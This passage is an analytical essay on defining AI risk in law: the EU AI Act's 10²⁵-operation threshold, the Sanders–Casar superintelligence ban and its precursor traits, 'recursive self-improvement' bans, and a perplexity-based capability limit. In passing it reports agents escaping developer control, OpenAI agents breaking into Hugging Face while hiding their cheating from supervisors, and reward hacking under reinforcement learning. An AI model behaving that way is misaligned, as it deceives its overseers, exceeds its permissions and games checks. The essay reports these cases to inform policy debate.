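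Campaigners now also use "systemic risk" in the Code's sense. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The letter described a "seismic shift in systemic risk" in 2026, citing models' new ability to carry out cyberattacks and the escapes of AI agents from their developers' control. The same newsletter reports that the AI Office briefed its advisory forum in November on the automation of AI research, so this omitted risk is again under discussion.

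### How a model enters the tier

Under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The European Commission expects a developer to estimate how many operations training will use before a large run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold of 10²⁵. The duties of the higher tier apply once the model has high-impact capabilities or exceeds the threshold. They include testing the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft.

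The company can contest the classification by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it agrees. A company that trained a video generator or an inefficient language model could use this procedure. The procedure corrects some of the over-inclusion that any compute threshold causes and puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about the model.

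Safeguards generally don't help a company argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk tier. In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards to keep its risks acceptable still presents systemic risk. Anthropic, for example, could not remove Claude Fable from the tier by pointing to its filters for biology and hacking. For this purpose, the EU treats systemic risk as a property of the model and safeguards as a way to manage it.

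The Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. A distilled model that performs as well as the leaders falls outside California's definition of a frontier model if its own training took too little compute, but the Commission could still add it to the European tier. The Act lists factors for officials to consider, including the model's size, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. Here the law again resembles the rules for banks and platforms, which look at how many others a company could affect.

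The main weakness of designation is that somebody has to notice the model first. The threshold is similarly weak because it relies on what developers report. The open letter in Uuk's newsletter objects that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures and test results.

### An outdated threshold

The 10²⁵ figure dates from the 2023 negotiations, and the number of models above it has grown since. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported in February that, by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2 had crossed it. In the third draft of the Code, a month later, the chairs still assumed that the tier would contain only "a small number" of models and developers. They had written 16 commitments for that tier, compared with two for general-purpose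 models as a whole. If the tier grows, duties designed for a few leading companies will apply to many others without any change to the law.

Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and it can do so without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September on an update.

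France's position was also industrial policy, because Mistral's model was above the threshold and having a European developer doesn't make a model safer. If the EU had raised the threshold to 10²⁶ in mid-2025, that model would no longer have been automatically presumed to pose systemic risk, and neither would 30 of the other 32 models on Epoch AI's list.

Other critics objected to relying on a single number. The Brussels research centre CERRE (2025) argued that compute thresholds departed from the Act's original, technology-neutral approach. Raising the threshold would not answer that objection. Better criteria for designation might, but the Commission seems to have given them less attention. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note seen by MLex, lists the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities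 and the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised". That order is risky because a higher threshold removes models from the tier automatically, and the Commission would then need good criteria to put the dangerous ones back.

In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and governments were still asking for an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission has reduced the pressure slightly by counting all versions a developer derives from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if they are sold under different names.

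The two older regimes need less attention to stay up to date.

| | Banks | Platforms | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Average share of the largest banks' activity | Monthly users in the EU | Training compute |
| Line | 1.3% | 45 million | 10²⁵ operations |
| What keeps it up to date | Supervisors recalculate the shares every year | The Commission must adjust the line to a tenth of the EU's population when that changes by 5% | The Commission decides when a change is necessary |

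A relative score works for banks because the harm from a bank's failure depends on its share of the financial system. If the system doubles in size and the bank doesn't grow, its failure matters less. Defining the AI tier by each model's share of some total would likewise keep about the same number of models in it, but a model that can help make weapons does not become safer when other models grow. Relative definitions of "frontier AI" have the same problem. A relative threshold would suit the systemic risk in the 2025 international report, which depends on how much of the economy relies on one supplier. For the Code's weapons risk, the threshold should move only when there is new evidence about what models of a given size can do, or when society's defences improve.

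There was no public sign of a decision at either of the Act's main advisory meetings in November 2026. The threshold does not appear in the Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting or in Uuk's summary of the meeting of national governments on 18 November. Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission adopts a new figure, so a change adopted in December would not normally apply before March 2027.

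## "Superintelligence": defining a thing in order to ban or limit it

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have to define something that, on most definitions, nobody has built. The European Commission, by contrast, can revise its compute threshold by looking at models that companies have already trained. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a similar effort in Britain. The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), but Casar already treats its wording as the starting point for a narrower ban.

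The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition depends only on performance, regardless of how the intellect works or who made it. That suited Bostrom, who wanted to ask what would happen if one existed.

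Others use the word more loosely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than greatly exceeding them, and expects it by 2030. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His usage includes existing chatbots.

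### What a criminal ban needs

American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. If a law makes it a crime to build a certain kind of system, developers need a way to tell beforehand whether a system would be illegal. Bostrom's definition cannot give them one, because it depends on how well the system performs, which they learn only after building it. By then they have committed the crime and, if the bill's supporters are right about the danger, it may be too late to switch the system off.

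The bill's main definition also changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The text of 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

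Suppose a model beats the average adult at 80 out of 100 kinds of mental work, the average professional at 45 and the best expert at 10. If the comparison is with the average adult, both the September summary and the later wording cover the model, because it beats people at most tasks. If the comparison is with professionals, the September summary might still cover it, since 45 could well count as "a broad range", but the later wording would not, because 45 is less than half. Neither version specifies which humans to compare the model with, and a prosecutor and a developer would choose differently.

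### Running today's systems through the precursor list

The bill deals with the timing problem by also banning earlier steps. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six such characteristics. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. Deployment would include a company's internal use, which California's transparency reports leave out.

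Reason argues that the ban would cover AI already in use. Together, Reason and Roll Call name five of the six traits. The table applies those five to a leading AI agent of 2026 and to a poker program that has learned to bluff.

| Precursor trait | Leading AI agent | Poker program |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Probably | No |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes | No |
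| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Probably | No |
| Can deceive humans | Yes | Yes, read literally |
| Can modify its own functions | Arguable | Arguable, while it learns |

The Hugging Face break-in is enough to establish that the agent has two of the traits. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The weapons trait is slightly less certain. Anthropic reported that one of its models could meaningfully help someone make a known weapon, but a defence lawyer could argue that this is different from designing one. On self-modification, an agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools but does not normally change its own parameters while it runs.

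The research trait has attracted the most argument. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A developer could still argue that automating a quarter of the work is not automating "the process". The sponsors would find it awkward to agree, since they claimed in their press release that today's models "can automate research to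 build smarter AI".

Reason is therefore right about leading agents, and would be right even if the research trait were removed. This may not be a flaw, because the sponsors cited these same abilities as reasons for the bill. In Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept is a future machine that outperforms humanity, while the operative concept includes products that companies sell now. A voter who supports a ban on "superintelligence" may not know that the term also covers those products.

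The poker program shows a different problem, because bluffing is deception but nobody fears that it will lead to superintelligence. If a listed trait is enough by itself, the program is illegal. If a prosecutor must also show that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in this particular system, the program is legal, but prosecutors would need expert testimony about the future of AI in every case against a larger system. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts tend to prefer the reading that favours the defendant.

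### Why the sponsors want to act early

According to Roll Call, Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let industry leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. He compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the bill's aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path.

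If a superintelligence could resist being shut down, a law that applies only once such a system exists is useless, so an effective ban must also cover systems that are not yet superintelligent. This is a sound argument for listing some precursors, but it leaves open how close to superintelligence a system should be before the ban applies. A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence may be many steps away from it.

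The list is also easier to apply in advance than it looks, at least for the leading companies. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and in American law recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A company whose last model could hack its way out of a test knows that a bigger successor probably can too, so it would struggle to defend training one. A start-up with no earlier model has much less evidence of what its model will be able to do.

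The bill uses a simpler test for its temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the AI Act. A developer can check before training whether a system will reach that threshold.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it would be "a really important priority" for the new Congress and might win Republican votes. When asked how the skinny bill would work, he pointed to the larger bill. According to Reason, the larger bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it.

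Casar would need to write a definition, because people already disagree about whether the process has started. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) uses the term for current AI speeding up the training and improvement of future models, and concludes that this is in its "early-to-middle stages". The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute warned that systems that improve themselves without human involvement are coming closer. A ban based on Linch's definition would affect work that laboratories do every day, but might not affect anyone yet if it used the directors' description instead.

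Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at general progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on the evidence in METR's report, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

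A legal limit on "acceleration" would also have to specify whether it applies to research work or to overall progress. Linch explains that AI speeds up research work but does not supply more chips or data, and that the easiest discoveries come first. AI must therefore speed up research work by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. A twofold limit would be far stricter if it applied to research work than if it applied to progress.

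Casar's idea could prohibit conduct, which is an advantage because a developer may not know what abilities a model will have but does know whether it is letting a model run experiments and choose the next design without supervision. Congress could limit the share of research done that way, and models for medicine or translation would stay legal. Companies already count something similar; Anthropic's 26% is an example. But they could get around the limit by employing someone to approve every decision without reading it, so inspectors would have to check what supervisors actually do.

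Not everyone thinks a ban is necessary. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical of recursive self-improvement. GovAI says diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks could slow it down, but reads the preliminary evidence as suggesting that the feedback could overcome them. If the sceptics are right, a ban would mostly slow down ordinary research.

### A limit measured in perplexity

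On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory could pass one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

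A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, an engineer takes the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, p₁ to pₙ, multiplies them, and takes the nth root of the inverse:

Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Here are two models predicting the same four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Product | Perplexity |
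|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/256 | 4 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1/16 | 2 |

Model A has a perplexity of 4, which means its average uncertainty is that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Model B has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which connects compute to capability in Heim and Koessler's account. Perplexity is therefore a more direct proxy for capability than compute is. A limit on it would cover a model that reached the same loss with less compute, which a compute threshold would miss. Because scaling laws predict loss fairly well, a developer could also estimate before training whether a model would cross the threshold, which is harder to do with either Bostrom's definition or the list of precursors.

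Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, however. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next token. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, with models that nobody would call superintelligent. Perplexity can rank models, but someone would have to decide on other grounds which value corresponds to a given lead over human ability.

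Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan knows the measure well because he helped lead the 2020 research that made scaling laws famous. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that laboratories could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

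The table of two models shows how easily a developer could game the score. If model B's developer halved every probability in the bottom row and spread the remainder thinly over thousands of irrelevant tokens, the model's perplexity would double to 4, the same as model A's. But the likely tokens would keep their order, so a program that always picks the most likely token would write the same text as before. Inspectors with access to the model could look for such tricks, but a published score would not reveal them.

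The other two objections are connected. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for results, such as code that passes its tests, instead of training it to predict text. This can make the model much better at long tasks without lowering its perplexity on ordinary writing, so a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way. A known danger of the method is that a model may learn to satisfy whatever checks its work instead of doing the work properly. A limit meant to make AI safer could then favour a riskier training method.

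A defender of Pachocki's idea could combine perplexity with tests on long tasks, or also limit the compute used for reinforcement learning. Either change would answer part of Kaplan's case but make the rule more complicated. Kaplan's company has not solved the problem either. In October, its head of federal affairs wrote that it was still working out "if or how" its newest ideas about pacing AI could become policy language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

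An agreement among laboratories can work with a rougher measure than a criminal law can, because its members can revise the measure at their next meeting, though they can also revise it to suit themselves. Casar had objected in September that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

### How much error a ban can tolerate

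If a definition mistakenly covers a harmless model, a reporting duty gives its developer some paperwork, but a ban deprives the public of all the model's benefits. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the bill, mentions faster medical research and lower costs for families as possible benefits.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model that the definition misses would do $1 trillion in damage, and that banning a harmless one would forfeit $10 billion in benefits. A ban that always works is then worthwhile for any class of models in which more than about 1 in 100 is dangerous. If a report costs $1 million and leads officials to prevent the damage in only 1% of dangerous cases, reporting is worthwhile when more than 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A legislature can therefore use a much cruder definition for a reporting duty than for a ban.

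The result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. Someone who values human survival at a thousand times the first figure would support the ban even if only 1 model in 100,000 was dangerous, and so would tolerate a very over-inclusive definition. Scholz and ITIF could therefore disagree about the bill even if they agreed on the definition.

Two other American proposals risk different errors. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI to give officials evidence to act on. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, but only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*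 (Merchant, 2026). Merchant calls the proposal "a bad joke". The bill would seldom block a harmless model, but officials would have to allow a dangerous one if they could not prove that a disaster was imminent.

A permanent ban is also hard to correct, because it forbids building the system that would show whether the fear was justified. The AI researcher Gary Marcus opposes the bill partly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a permanent, unilateral ban but would consider a pause of some years, until people know more about regulation and about making AI do what they intend. An earlier call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, quoted in a March bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), asked for a prohibition that would last only until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support.

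A temporary pause also needs a definition of when it ends. The bill's pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Officials could easily check both conditions, but the department could meet them before anyone had learned how to control a superintelligence.
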